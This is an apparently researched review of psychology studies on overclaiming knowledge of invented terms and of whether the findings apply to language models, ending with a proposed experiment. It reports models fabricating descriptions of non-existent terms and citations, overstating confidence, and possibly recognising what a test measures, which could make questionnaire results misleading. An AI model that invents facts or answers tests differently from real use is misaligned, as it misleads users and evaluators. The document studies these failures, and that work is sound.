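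Training could also move a model along this direction. Examples full of invented facts had this effect, but so did some that merely contained mistakes, such as faulty answers to medical questions. Tuning a model on faulty medical answers may therefore make it more inclined to invent things in general, as well as making it wrong about those questions. The quality of a field's training examples is therefore important, but this finding doesn't suggest that accurate medical text would have the same effect.

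The team did not study expert roles, and no one seems to have checked whether "You are an experienced cardiologist" moves a model towards or away from the hallucination direction. An expert role might make a model write more detail without changing how readily it invents things. Each answer would then contain more inventions even though the model had not moved along the hallucination direction, and asking for a shorter answer would remove most of the problem. If the role did move the model along that direction, even its short answers would contain more inventions.

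## What happens when people are led to feel like experts?

People who feel like experts in a subject are more likely to claim they know things in it that don't exist, which psychologists call overclaiming. In one experiment, taking an easy geography quiz made people feel more expert and overclaim more. People who really know a subject, by contrast, overclaim somewhat less.

### The over-claiming technique

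In 1972, Phillips and Clancy asked consumers how familiar they were with a list of nonexistent items. Any claim of familiarity was false, so a high total was a sign of exaggeration. But with only invented items, researchers can't tell how much a person knows. In *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003), Paulhus, Harms and colleagues mixed invented items with real ones and scored both.

Their full questionnaire has 150 items in ten categories, such as fine arts, life sciences and consumer products. Each category has 12 real items and 3 invented ones that look as if they belong there. In the physical sciences, for example, "plate tectonics" and "photon" appear alongside "cholarine" and "ultra-lipid". People rate their familiarity with each item from 0 (never heard of it) to 6 (know it very well).

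Paulhus and colleagues turn these ratings into yes-or-no claims using six cutoffs. At the lowest cutoff, any rating above 0 counts as a claim to know the item, and at the highest, only a 6 does. A rating of 3 for "cholarine" is therefore a false alarm at the three lowest cutoffs but not at the three highest. They calculate the signal detection measures d′ (accuracy) and c (readiness to say "I know this") at each cutoff, then average each measure across the cutoffs.

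At the lowest cutoff, 137 Canadian students claimed to know 44% of the real items and 25% of the invented ones. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of about 0.4. The positive c means that the students claimed to know invented items despite leaning towards saying they had never heard of something.

The two measures were related to different traits. More accurate students tended to score higher on an IQ test (standardised coefficient 0.52). Students who claimed knowledge more freely tended to score higher for narcissism (0.35), and classmates who had met them in seven weekly discussion groups rated them as more boastful (0.35).

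In an earlier trial with 44 students, those who claimed knowledge more freely also rated their own general knowledge higher (correlation 0.40). This was a hint that overclaiming depends on how much people think they know, but with so few students, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6.

### Feeling expert in one subject

*When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015) tested whether people overclaim most in the subjects they think they know. Its five studies had 570 participants in total, according to *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* (Fradera, 2015).

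In the first study, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and their knowledge of 15 financial terms, three of which were invented. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* lists the invented terms as "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". The real terms included inflation and home equity. People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, and a second study on finance had the same result.

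The relationship between feeling expert and overclaiming was independent of how much people actually knew about finance. So it does not seem to be explained by people who feel expert knowing more and having more half-remembered terms to confuse. If two people had the same real knowledge, the one who felt more expert could be expected to overclaim more.

The next study covered several subjects, including biology, philosophy and literature. People who rated their biology knowledge highly were especially likely to overclaim about biology, and the same was true of the other subjects. Fradera adds that the relationship remained after the researchers allowed for people's confidence in their general knowledge. Without this result, the finance studies might only show that people who feel expert in everything also claim to know everything.

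The result is compatible with the earlier trial by Paulhus and colleagues, in which people who overclaimed in one of the ten categories tended to overclaim in the others. Some people overclaim more than others whatever the subject, and each person also overclaims more in the subjects where they feel expert.

In another study, the researchers warned 49 participants that some of the terms were made up. The made-up terms included "meta-toxins" and "bio-sexual". People became more willing to say they had never heard of a term, but those who felt like experts still overclaimed more than the others.

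Paulhus and colleagues had found much the same with narcissism. They told some of 239 students that "some of the items in this inventory do not exist" and told the rest only that some were very difficult. Students who noticed the warning claimed less, but the more narcissistic ones still claimed more than their classmates. (The more narcissistic students were also more likely to report having seen the warning, apparently whether or not they had received it.)

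The relationship with felt expertise is better established than the finding that the warning left it unchanged. With 49 people, an observed correlation of 0.40 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.61. The warning evidently didn't remove the relationship, but it could have weakened it considerably without the researchers being able to detect the change.

### The geography quiz

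In all the studies above, people arrived with their own sense of expertise, so some other difference between them could explain the results. In their last study, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning tried to change participants' sense of expertise. They randomly assigned participants to take an easy quiz on famous US cities, a hard quiz on obscure places, or no quiz. Everyone then rated how familiar they were with various US places, a few of which didn't exist.

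People who took the easy quiz rated their knowledge of geography higher than people who took the hard quiz or no quiz, and were more likely to claim to know invented places, such as "Cashmere, Oregon". This can't be only because the hard quiz made people more cautious, since the easy-quiz group also overclaimed more than the group that took no quiz.

Some people who claimed to know Cashmere, Oregon, may have been remembering the real town of Cashmere in neighbouring Washington. But such people should have been about equally common in the three groups, so this confusion doesn't explain why more people claimed to know the Oregon town after an easy quiz.

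Besides making one group feel more expert, the quiz had them read a series of famous place names they recognised. It may also have improved their mood or got them used to giving confident answers. Any of these could make people more willing to claim to know an unfamiliar place. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an easy quiz increases overclaiming, but somewhat weaker evidence that feeling expert is the reason.

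The real places on the list included Philadelphia and the National Mall. People recognised these whichever quiz they had taken, probably because they are so well known. A list with more obscure real places would better test whether feeling expert makes people more willing to claim they know any place, real or invented, or makes them worse at telling the two apart. The first seems more likely, since an easy quiz would not reduce anyone's knowledge of geography.

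### Real expertise

Fradera wrote in his headline that experts are especially prone to claiming more than they know, and in his article he described the people who overclaimed as "more knowledgeable in a given area". The 2015 studies support this only for people who believed they were knowledgeable. The same team examined real knowledge nine years later.

In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) report that the more people really know about a topic, the less likely they are to claim knowledge of invented terms in it. They combined the results of 17 of their own studies in a meta-analysis, compared experts with novices in medicine and in developmental psychology, and ran an experiment that manipulated expertise. The experiment matters because people who choose to study medicine may differ from others in many ways besides their medical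 knowledge.

The researchers describe the protection that real knowledge gives against overclaiming as modest. It was greatest among people who felt expert, who are also the most prone to overclaim. So if two people are both sure they know a lot about finance, the one who does should be noticeably less likely to claim familiarity with the invented term "pre-rated stocks".

People usually gain knowledge and confidence in their expertise together, which makes the effect of training hard to predict. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each extra point of confidence on a ten-point scale raises the share of invented terms a person claims to know by 3 percentage points, and each extra point of real knowledge lowers it by 1. A short course that adds one point of knowledge and three of confidence would then raise the share by 8 percentage points, while years of practice that add six points of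 knowledge and one of confidence would lower it by 3. A beginner's course could therefore increase overclaiming even though knowledge reduces it.

Real experts still overclaim. Malina (2025), in *WSB's Stav Atir Explains Why We Claim to Know the Unknowable*, reports that about 39% of the physicians in one study claimed to know at least one non-existent medical term. How bad this is depends on how many invented terms they saw. If each physician had the same independent chance of claiming each term, that chance was about 15% if there were three terms and about 5% if there were ten.

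Atir and colleagues found that more knowledgeable people also judged their knowledge more automatically, and that more automatic judgments went with less false familiarity. People who knew less were more likely to deliberate, and may have reasoned themselves into thinking they knew an invented term. For example, someone who thinks about "annualized credit" long enough can guess roughly what it might mean, then mistake the guess for a memory.

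This seems to conflict with Atir's own advice, which Malina quotes, to "go through that extra mental step" when unsure, but she means testing oneself, for example by looking for concrete evidence of the knowledge. Extra thought probably helps only when people try to recall where they learned a term, rather than consider whether it sounds familiar.

### Invented mathematics in schools

The largest study of overclaiming used PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-old pupils. In 2012, PISA asked pupils how familiar they were with 16 mathematical concepts, such as "exponential function". Three of the concepts didn't exist. *Serious Scholarly Research on B.S* (Forster, 2019) lists them as "proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction".

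In *Bullshitters. Who Are They and What Do We Know about Their Lives?* (2019), Jerrim, Parker and Shure analysed answers from more than 40,000 pupils in nine English-speaking countries. They found that overclaiming differed substantially between countries, between boys and girls, and between social classes. Pupils who overclaimed were also highly overconfident, and more likely to believe that they worked hard, persevered at tasks and were popular.

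The sample is so large that these patterns are very unlikely to have arisen by chance, and it consists of school pupils rather than the university students and paid volunteers used in much psychological research. But the study didn't change how expert the pupils felt, so it doesn't test whether confidence leads to overclaiming. The results fit that idea, but some third trait might produce both.

That third trait may be a habit of agreeing. Pupils who tick the most positive answer to every question will claim to know "subjunctive scaling" and also appear hard-working, persistent and popular. Their answers would produce some of the same correlations even if they were not unusually confident in mathematics.

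"Proper number" is also less obviously invented than the other two, because pupils learn the real term "proper fraction" at school. A pupil who claims to know "proper number" may have misread it or be thinking of proper fractions. Such mistakes affect the overall rate more than the comparisons between groups, unless some groups have learned the real term better than others.

### Replications

The correlation between feeling like an expert and overclaiming is well supported. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning have found it repeatedly in different subjects, and researchers outside their group have also found it, for example with made-up book titles. An internal meta-analysis is less convincing than the same number of studies by independent teams, because any weakness in one group's methods may affect all of its studies. Still, a chance result would be unlikely to recur so often.

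We know of no independent attempt to repeat the quiz experiment, though the team has made the data and materials public. The claim that feeling like an expert causes overclaiming therefore depends mainly on this experiment and later ones by the same team.

Studies have not always found a relationship between overclaiming and narcissism. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* reports no relationship between overclaiming and the "dark triad" (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) or willingness to take risks. It does report a medium-sized correlation between overclaiming and confidence. Confidence therefore appears to predict overclaiming more reliably than narcissism does, although the paper notes that a third factor, such as a feeling of knowing, could cause both confidence and overclaiming.

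### Inferring knowledge from expertise

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning think people partly infer what they know. Someone unsure whether they know the term "annualized credit" may reason, perhaps without noticing, that they must know it because they know a lot about finance. This would explain why people overclaim in the subjects where they feel expert, and why changing how expert they feel changes how much they overclaim.

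The team's later experiments are the best evidence for this account. The newsletter of the journal that published them (OBHDP, 2025) describes seven studies in which people saw invented terms alongside real ones that were either familiar or unfamiliar. For example, the invented term "reversed index" might appear with the familiar terms "bond", "debt" and "annuity", or with the unfamiliar terms "hurdle rate" and "realized volatility". People claimed more knowledge of the invented terms when the real ones were familiar.

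The opposite result was also plausible, since an unknown term ought to stand out more among words that everyone knows. The researchers' explanation is that people who recognise most of a list conclude that they know the topic, and so must know the rest of the list too. People's self-reported knowledge did statistically account for the list's effect. This is weaker evidence than the effect itself, because the researchers controlled which terms people saw but not what they concluded from them.

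The same process could explain the geography quiz. People who have just answered easy questions about famous cities may conclude that they know US geography and have therefore probably heard of Cashmere, Oregon.

### False familiarity

An invented term can also seem familiar because of its parts. Fradera gives the example of someone who finds "meta-toxin" and "retroplex" familiar because they know words such as "metabolic" and "complex". Paulhus and colleagues suggest that "cholarine" may attract people who have heard of chlorine but not people who haven't, and that some may take it for a typing error. On this account, people really feel that they recognize the term but are mistaken about why.

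This almost certainly happens, since invented terms have to sound plausible for anyone to claim to know them. But if it were the complete explanation, people who know more real terms should overclaim more, because they have more to confuse, and people with more real knowledge overclaimed less. It also doesn't explain why more people claim to know the same invented terms when they appear in a list of familiar words, or why an easy quiz on other cities would make an invented town sound more familiar.

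The most plausible explanation is that the parts of an invented term make it feel vaguely familiar, and people who feel like experts are more inclined to infer from that feeling that they know the term. Real experts recognize more of the parts, which can mislead them, but they also know the complete terms better, and the second effect seems to be slightly larger.

Paulhus and colleagues also mention preliminary evidence that a general memory bias, independent of narcissism, partly determines how much people overclaim. Some people may feel more often than others that they have seen things before. That could help explain why the same people overclaim in many subjects, but it doesn't explain why they overclaim most in the subjects where they feel expert.

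### Careless answers

Ticking boxes without reading probably leads some people to claim they know invented items, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause. If it were, people should claim real and invented items at about the same rate, yet the students in the 2003 study claimed to know 44% of the real items and 25% of the invented ones. Random answers would also vary from one occasion to the next, but in the trial with 44 students, scores taken eight weeks apart had a correlation of 0.80.

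A habit of always choosing high numbers could be just as stable, so Paulhus and colleagues reversed the rating scale in one category, making a high number mean less familiarity. People who overclaimed in the other categories still overclaimed in that one, which they would not have done if they always chose high numbers.

Careless answering also can't explain why people who feel expert in biology overclaim especially in that subject, or why those who took an easy quiz overclaimed more than those who took none. Carelessness is a more serious concern for the school study, because pupils have little reason to read every item in a long questionnaire closely.

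### Trying to impress

People sometimes overclaim to look good. Paulhus and colleagues asked 76 students to answer one set of items honestly and a second set to make the best possible impression. The students claimed more in the second set, even though the researchers had told them that some items didn't exist and that their answers were anonymous.

This explanation fits ordinary overclaiming less well. Under normal instructions, students who scored higher on a test of managing other people's impressions did not overclaim more. The pupils in the PISA study also had little to gain by overclaiming. Shure points out in Inverse's *An Alarming Contributor to the Wage Gap?* that their answers were anonymous and had no consequences, whereas people in other studies may have wanted to avoid looking stupid.

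The warning about fictitious terms is a more direct test of whether people who felt expert were only pretending. If they were, they should have become much more careful once they knew a false claim could expose them. Everyone became somewhat more careful, so a wish to impress may add to overclaiming in general. But people who felt expert still overclaimed more than the others, which suggests that they believed their claims.

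People who had just done well on the geography quiz may also have pretended to know Cashmere, Oregon, because they felt that the researchers now expected them to know some geography. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment and paying people for every place they correctly identify as invented. If those who took the easy quiz still overclaimed more when it cost them money, they probably believed that they had heard of the places.

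## Do the human findings on overclaiming apply to models?

As far as we know, nobody has tested the main human finding on a language model. To test it, a researcher would have to make a model act as if it were more expert, without teaching it anything, and then ask it about things that don't exist. Expert roles raise the confidence that some models state, and many models describe invented things as real, but no experiment has shown that the higher confidence leads to the false descriptions.

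### What could stand for feeling expert

The easy geography quiz changed how much people thought they knew about geography without teaching them any. A role prompt also adds no knowledge, but *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* found that expert roles raised models' estimates of their own performance. The study showed a model ten questions at a time and asked how many it could answer correctly. It asked for the answers separately.

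A model could raise its estimate just because it predicts that experts do well. The researchers analyse these estimates as judgements about other people. An actor playing a surgeon might guess that the surgeon would pass a medical exam without feeling any more able to pass it himself. The estimate would be a good counterpart to a person's feeling of expertise only if it also changed how the model responded to an unfamiliar term.

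Asking models how knowledgeable they are doesn't help much in testing whether the human findings apply to them. Psychologists compare people who rate their own knowledge highly with people who don't. According to *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026), nearly all models rate themselves as knowledgeable and competent, so there are almost no models in the second group.

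A run of easy questions would be closer to the human experiment, because nobody would have to tell the model that it was an expert. But a model's earlier answers stay in its input, and models tend to continue patterns, so after ten definite answers a model is likely to give an eleventh even if nothing resembling confidence has changed.

Models may also be less sensitive than people to how easy a quiz was. People tend to underestimate their scores on easy tests and overestimate them on hard ones, but their estimates still rise and fall with their results. The estimates from Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 hardly changed with accuracy. GPT-4o's estimates followed its accuracy more closely, but less closely than people's. All three are 2024 models, so newer ones may differ.

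Domain tuning can add knowledge as well as change how a model writes, so it is more like a medical degree than an easy quiz. If a tuned model describes more invented diseases, we can't tell whether it has learned to write like an expert or learned the field badly.

### Invented terms and claims to know them

Invented terms that lead people to overclaim may not have the same effect on models. People claim to know "cholarine" partly because it looks like "chlorine", but a model processes text as tokens, which may split a word in a place that hides the resemblance. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reports that models' judgements about made-up words did not consistently agree with people's more often than chance. It suggests tokenisation as one explanation, since a model receives each word split in only one way.

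A questionnaire written for people could therefore be too easy for a model. Invented terms that recombine whole words, such as "urodynamic carotid stenosis", are probably a better test because the words themselves are familiar.

The sound of a name can also reveal that it is invented. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) separates questions where the name sounds invented, such as "What is the capital of Karvistan?", from questions where only knowledge of the world would help. A model that rejects Karvistan may still accept an invented town with an ordinary name.

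Signal detection theory assumes that real items feel more familiar than invented ones, and models could have an equivalent of this familiarity. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates it from the probability a model assigns to each next token. True statements were the most familiar on average, followed by false ones and then fictional ones. Artificial statements were the least familiar, even though the researchers had built them to resemble the others in wording. We can use this measure without assuming that a model experiences familiarity.

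It is harder to find a model equivalent for a person's claim to know something. People rate their familiarity with an item from 0 to 6, and nobody asks them to explain it. The closest task for a model is saying whether a term exists, but in ordinary use models write descriptions, with symptoms and dates. Some of the students who claimed to know "cholarine" would presumably have backed down if asked to define it. Models, however, accept invented terms much more often when asked what the terms mean than when asked whether they exist.

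### An overclaiming questionnaire for GPT-3.5

In June 2023, Speed gave GPT-3.5 Paulhus and colleagues' questionnaire, hoping to capture the model's tendency to provide false information (*Assessing the nature of large language models*, 2023). The model got a perfect score on two consecutive days, so Speed dropped the questionnaire from the remaining sessions.

Two months earlier, more than half of the works that GPT-3.5 cited in Walters and Wilder's tests did not exist. The two studies may have used slightly different versions of the model, but the contrast is large. A model can apparently reject every invented term on a list and still invent references when asked to write a paper. Speed's conclusion that the questionnaire doesn't measure hallucination seems right, at least for invented references.

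GPT-3.5 may still overclaim sometimes, despite its perfect scores. The full questionnaire has 30 invented items. If Speed used all of them and the model claimed to know none, its true overclaiming rate on similar items could still be as high as about 10%. Repeating the same items the next day adds little information.

The model may also have seen the questionnaire, or papers about it, in training. Speed thought this was a minor concern because many of the tests were hard to find. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found signs that models had been trained on four other published questionnaires, with stronger signs for the two most-cited ones. It didn't examine the overclaiming questionnaire, so we can't tell whether exposure in training explains the perfect scores.

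A model might also recognize what a test is for. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports that models answered standard questionnaires as if they had stable traits, but that the probabilities they gave to responses in realistic situations showed no such pattern. This may be because the wording of the standard items makes the trait being measured obvious, as in an item about having "a forgiving nature". The purpose of a list that mixes "photon" with "ultra-lipid" may be nearly as obvious to a model trained on text about overclaiming.

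Speed's experiment couldn't have shown an effect of expertise in any case. For the personality tests, including this one, Speed asked the model to pretend that it wasn't an AI, but didn't compare an expert role with a novice role or no role. A starting rate of zero would make any rise easy to see in such a comparison.

### Self-image and other motives

People may overclaim partly to impress others or to think well of themselves. There is no established equivalent in models, although GPT-3.5 gave answers that would suggest such motives in a person. In Speed's tests, it scored higher than people on managing others' impressions and lower on self-deception. Its narcissism scores were above the human average in every session except the one in which Speed asked it to adopt a negative personality.

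In people, narcissism sometimes goes with overclaiming. GPT-3.5 didn't fit this pattern, scoring high on narcissism but showing no overclaiming. But this is one model, and most of its personality scores varied considerably between sessions. If models can identify what a questionnaire measures, the scores may reflect the model's prediction of how a certain kind of person would answer.

Models can also guess without any motive, because their training rewarded guessing. A person who overclaims to impress others might stop if nobody was watching, but a model's trained habit of guessing should persist no matter who reads the answer.

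### Invented entities in EHQ-3000

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested much newer models in August 2026. Their benchmark, EHQ-3000, does use fictitious items. Of its 3,000 questions, 750 are about invented people, organisations, places, scientific concepts and works. The rest are about recent events, obscure facts, and values that the researchers had removed from a document.

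The benchmark's score, the Epistemic Honesty Quotient, combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

EHQ = 0.30R + 0.45A + 0.25C

R is the share of answers that abstain or hedge, A is the share that avoid an unqualified falsehood, and C measures how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy when it gives a definite answer. Any definite answer about an invented thing is false, so R and A are equal for these questions and the score is 0.75R + 0.25C.

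Scores on the invented items ranged from 0.106 to 0.932 across 14 models. Since C must be between 0 and 1, these scores set limits on R. The best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, must have abstained or hedged on at least 91% of the invented items and given definite descriptions of the rest. The worst model abstained or hedged on at most 14%.

The software that sorted the answers to produce these rates made many mistakes. Two people checked 560 answers from the whole benchmark and found that the software had underestimated, by about 14 percentage points on average, how often models abstained or hedged. The error was smaller for the Claude models than for the others, which exaggerated the Claude models' lead, but they still took the top four places overall based on the human labels.

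The scoring is also more lenient than our definition of fabrication. An answer such as "Casper-Lew Syndrome may be a rare neurological condition" could earn credit as a hedge, although it treats the syndrome as real. The true fabrication rates could therefore be higher or lower than the scores suggest.

Every model received the same prompts, and none was given a role, so the results don't show whether expertise matters. There were also no matching questions about real people or places. Şenol and colleagues acknowledge that a model could get a high score either by recognising invented names or by declining to answer anything unfamiliar.

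Models that scored well on invented things also tended to score well on obscure real facts (a correlation of 0.91). This resembles the way people who overclaim in one subject tend to overclaim in others. The correlation may reflect general caution, because the benchmark also rewards abstaining on obscure facts. But scores on invented things were almost uncorrelated with scores on values missing from a document (−0.14, with a wide margin of error). Amazon's Nova Pro, for example, ranked tenth on invented things and first on missing values.

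Şenol and colleagues also found a problem with any attempt to measure a model's sense of expertise by asking for a number. They told models to state a confidence of 0 if they had given no factual answer. Depending on the model, 7% to 80% of abstentions came with a 0. Some models apparently gave their confidence that abstaining was right instead. So if a role changes the number, it may have done so by changing how the model interprets the scale.

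### Confidence and memorised problems

Kale argues in *Mirage of Mastery* that models overestimate their abilities because they have memorised solutions. If so, the effect would resemble that of the easy geography quiz. Kale asked four models to write science, technology, engineering and medical problems that they were confident of solving. Software then replaced technical terms with similar ones, translated the instructions into another language and changed the numbers by about 15%. The model had to solve each new version or say that it couldn't.

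The models often rejected altered but similar versions of problems they had just called solvable. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 rejected 79% of these versions, Mistral Large 58% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%. Kale takes this as evidence that the models' original confidence came from remembering the problem.

The change of prompt could also explain the rejections. The model wrote the original problem under one prompt and judged the altered version under another, which explicitly allowed it to decline. Kale reports no control in which the unaltered problem was given to the model under the second prompt, so we can't tell how many rejections came from the option to decline and how many from the changes to the problem.

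At least one of the published figures also seems to be wrong. Kale's second measure pairs up the original problem and its three altered versions, then takes the share of pairs on which the model's verdicts differ. Mistral Large rejected 96% of altered versions in science, so its verdicts must differ on at least 48% of pairs, but the reported figure is 34%.

Even if Kale's explanation is correct, the experiment measures something different from overclaiming. The problems were solvable and contained nothing fictitious, so a model that wrongly declares one too hard is claiming too little. The idea that remembered material inflates confidence is still worth testing with invented terms, because it predicts that models will accept more of them in fields where they have memorised the most.

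### Which human patterns models show

The table compares the main findings on people with the evidence on models.

| Finding in people | Do models show it? |
|---|---|
| Feeling expert goes with claiming to know more invented terms | Not tested |
| An easy quiz increases overclaiming | Not tested |
| The effect is strongest in a person's own subject | Not tested |
| A warning makes people more careful | Models show something similar |
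| People who feel expert still overclaim more after a warning | Not tested |
| Real knowledge modestly reduces overclaiming | Mixed results |
| People who overclaim in one subject tend to do so in others | Yes, when we compare one model with another |

"Not tested" means that we know of no test. Someone may have given a newer model an overclaiming questionnaire and called it something else.

The evidence on warnings comes from prompts that allow a model to be unsure. Fabrication fell when Naboulsi told models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. Naboulsi also describes work by Ren and colleagues in which leading 2026 models abstained on 27.3% of science problems when the prompt allowed it, up from 0%. A warning that some items are fake is stronger than permission to abstain, so it might have a larger effect.

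Even after the warning, people who felt expert still overclaimed more than others. If models behaved the same way, adding "some of these terms may not exist" to a prompt wouldn't cancel the effect of an expert role. Testing this requires giving models the same warning with and without the role.

It is also unknown whether a specialist model overclaims more in its own subject. Jung and Gonen tested medical models on invented medical terms and legal models on invented legal terms, but didn't test either group on the other's terms. We therefore can't tell whether SaulLM, a legal model, describes more invented terms in general or only those that sound legal. Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusals outside its assigned field suggest that a role limits which subjects a model will answer questions about, but those questions were about real things.

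Perceived and real expertise usually grow together in people, but they are easier to separate in models. A researcher can give a model an expert role without adding knowledge, and can compare a tuned model with the model it was tuned from while keeping the role the same. Jung and Gonen made the second comparison for three tuned models, and the results so far conflict.

### Designing the missing experiment

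The experiment needs to vary apparent expertise while keeping the questions the same. It could use terms from medicine and law in seven conditions: no role, a physician's role, a lawyer's role, a layperson's role, a neutral paragraph as long as the role prompts, an easy medical quiz and an easy legal quiz. The physician's role would match the medical terms but not the legal ones, and the lawyer's role would do the reverse. Any quirk in the wording of a role would affect its results on both sets of terms.

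If an easy medical quiz made a model accept more invented terms of every kind as real, the likely cause would be practice in giving definite answers. An increase only for medical terms would be closer to the human result. Each test question should come in a fresh conversation, after only the role or the quiz, so that one test answer can't influence the next.

The items should include 1,000 common real terms, 1,000 rare real terms and 1,000 non-existent ones, with half of each from medicine and half from law. The common terms would show whether a model was refusing everything, but they would be of little use for calculating d′ because a good model should recognise nearly all of them. The rare terms leave room for the hit rate to change.

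The non-existent terms need to be checked against real ones, and Naboulsi's method for invented titles is a good model. It rejected any title within three character changes of a real one, then used software to reject titles too similar in meaning to the nearest real works. In a trial, the second check caught all 30 near-duplicates but also rejected three of six titles that were merely related to a real one. It is better to discard some usable terms than to include one that exists. Generating new terms would also avoid the risk that the model had already seen them, as it may have with any published questionnaire.

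Each model would answer one question about whether each term exists and another about what it means. That makes 42,000 answers per model, about as many as Naboulsi collected from twelve models combined. The scorer should not know which condition an answer came from, and people should check a sample from every condition.

The experiment needs to control for answer length, because a role could add inventions just by making the model write more. The request for a meaning could limit every answer to two sentences. Repeating part of the experiment without that limit would show how many extra invented details the role produces in ordinary use.

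The results should include both d′ (accuracy) and c (caution), which researchers already calculate for models. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) did so for a model judging correct and deliberately wrong answers to 1,929 trivia questions. Here, different explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The model acts on apparent expertise, as people do | c falls for the matching expert and the matching quiz, and d′ stays the same |
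| The role gives better access to knowledge | d′ rises for the matching expert |
| Any description makes the model answer more readily | c falls for every role and for the neutral paragraph |
| The role only makes answers longer | No change in d′ or c, but more invented details when length is unlimited |

A thousand invented terms per condition would be enough to detect a modest effect. If two conditions have false-alarm rates of about 20% and the items are independent, the 95% margin on the difference between them is

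1.96 × √(2 × 0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

Using the same terms in both conditions usually narrows the margin of error. For example, if the role changed the model's answer on only 10% of the terms, with nearly as many changes in one direction as the other, the margin would be about 2 points. But terms built from the same few words would not be independent, so the researchers should use each word as rarely as possible.

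Even with 1,000 independent terms of each kind, the margin of error on a difference between conditions is about 0.18 for d′ (knowledge) and 0.09 for c (caution), assuming a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The experiment would therefore be better at detecting a change in caution than a small change in knowledge. Finding no detectable change in d′ would not rule out a slight gain or loss in knowledge.

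The researchers should use several wordings of each role and models from several companies, including at least one that most users would recognise as current. Testing many terms wouldn't make up for using only one model or one wording.

Adding a warning to half of the prompts would test whether a role still has an effect when the model is warned. Running every prompt on both Gemma 3 and MedGemma would compare apparent expertise with real expertise. In people, real knowledge reduced overclaiming most among those who felt expert. If models follow the same pattern, medical tuning should reduce false alarms more when the model is playing a physician than when it has no role.
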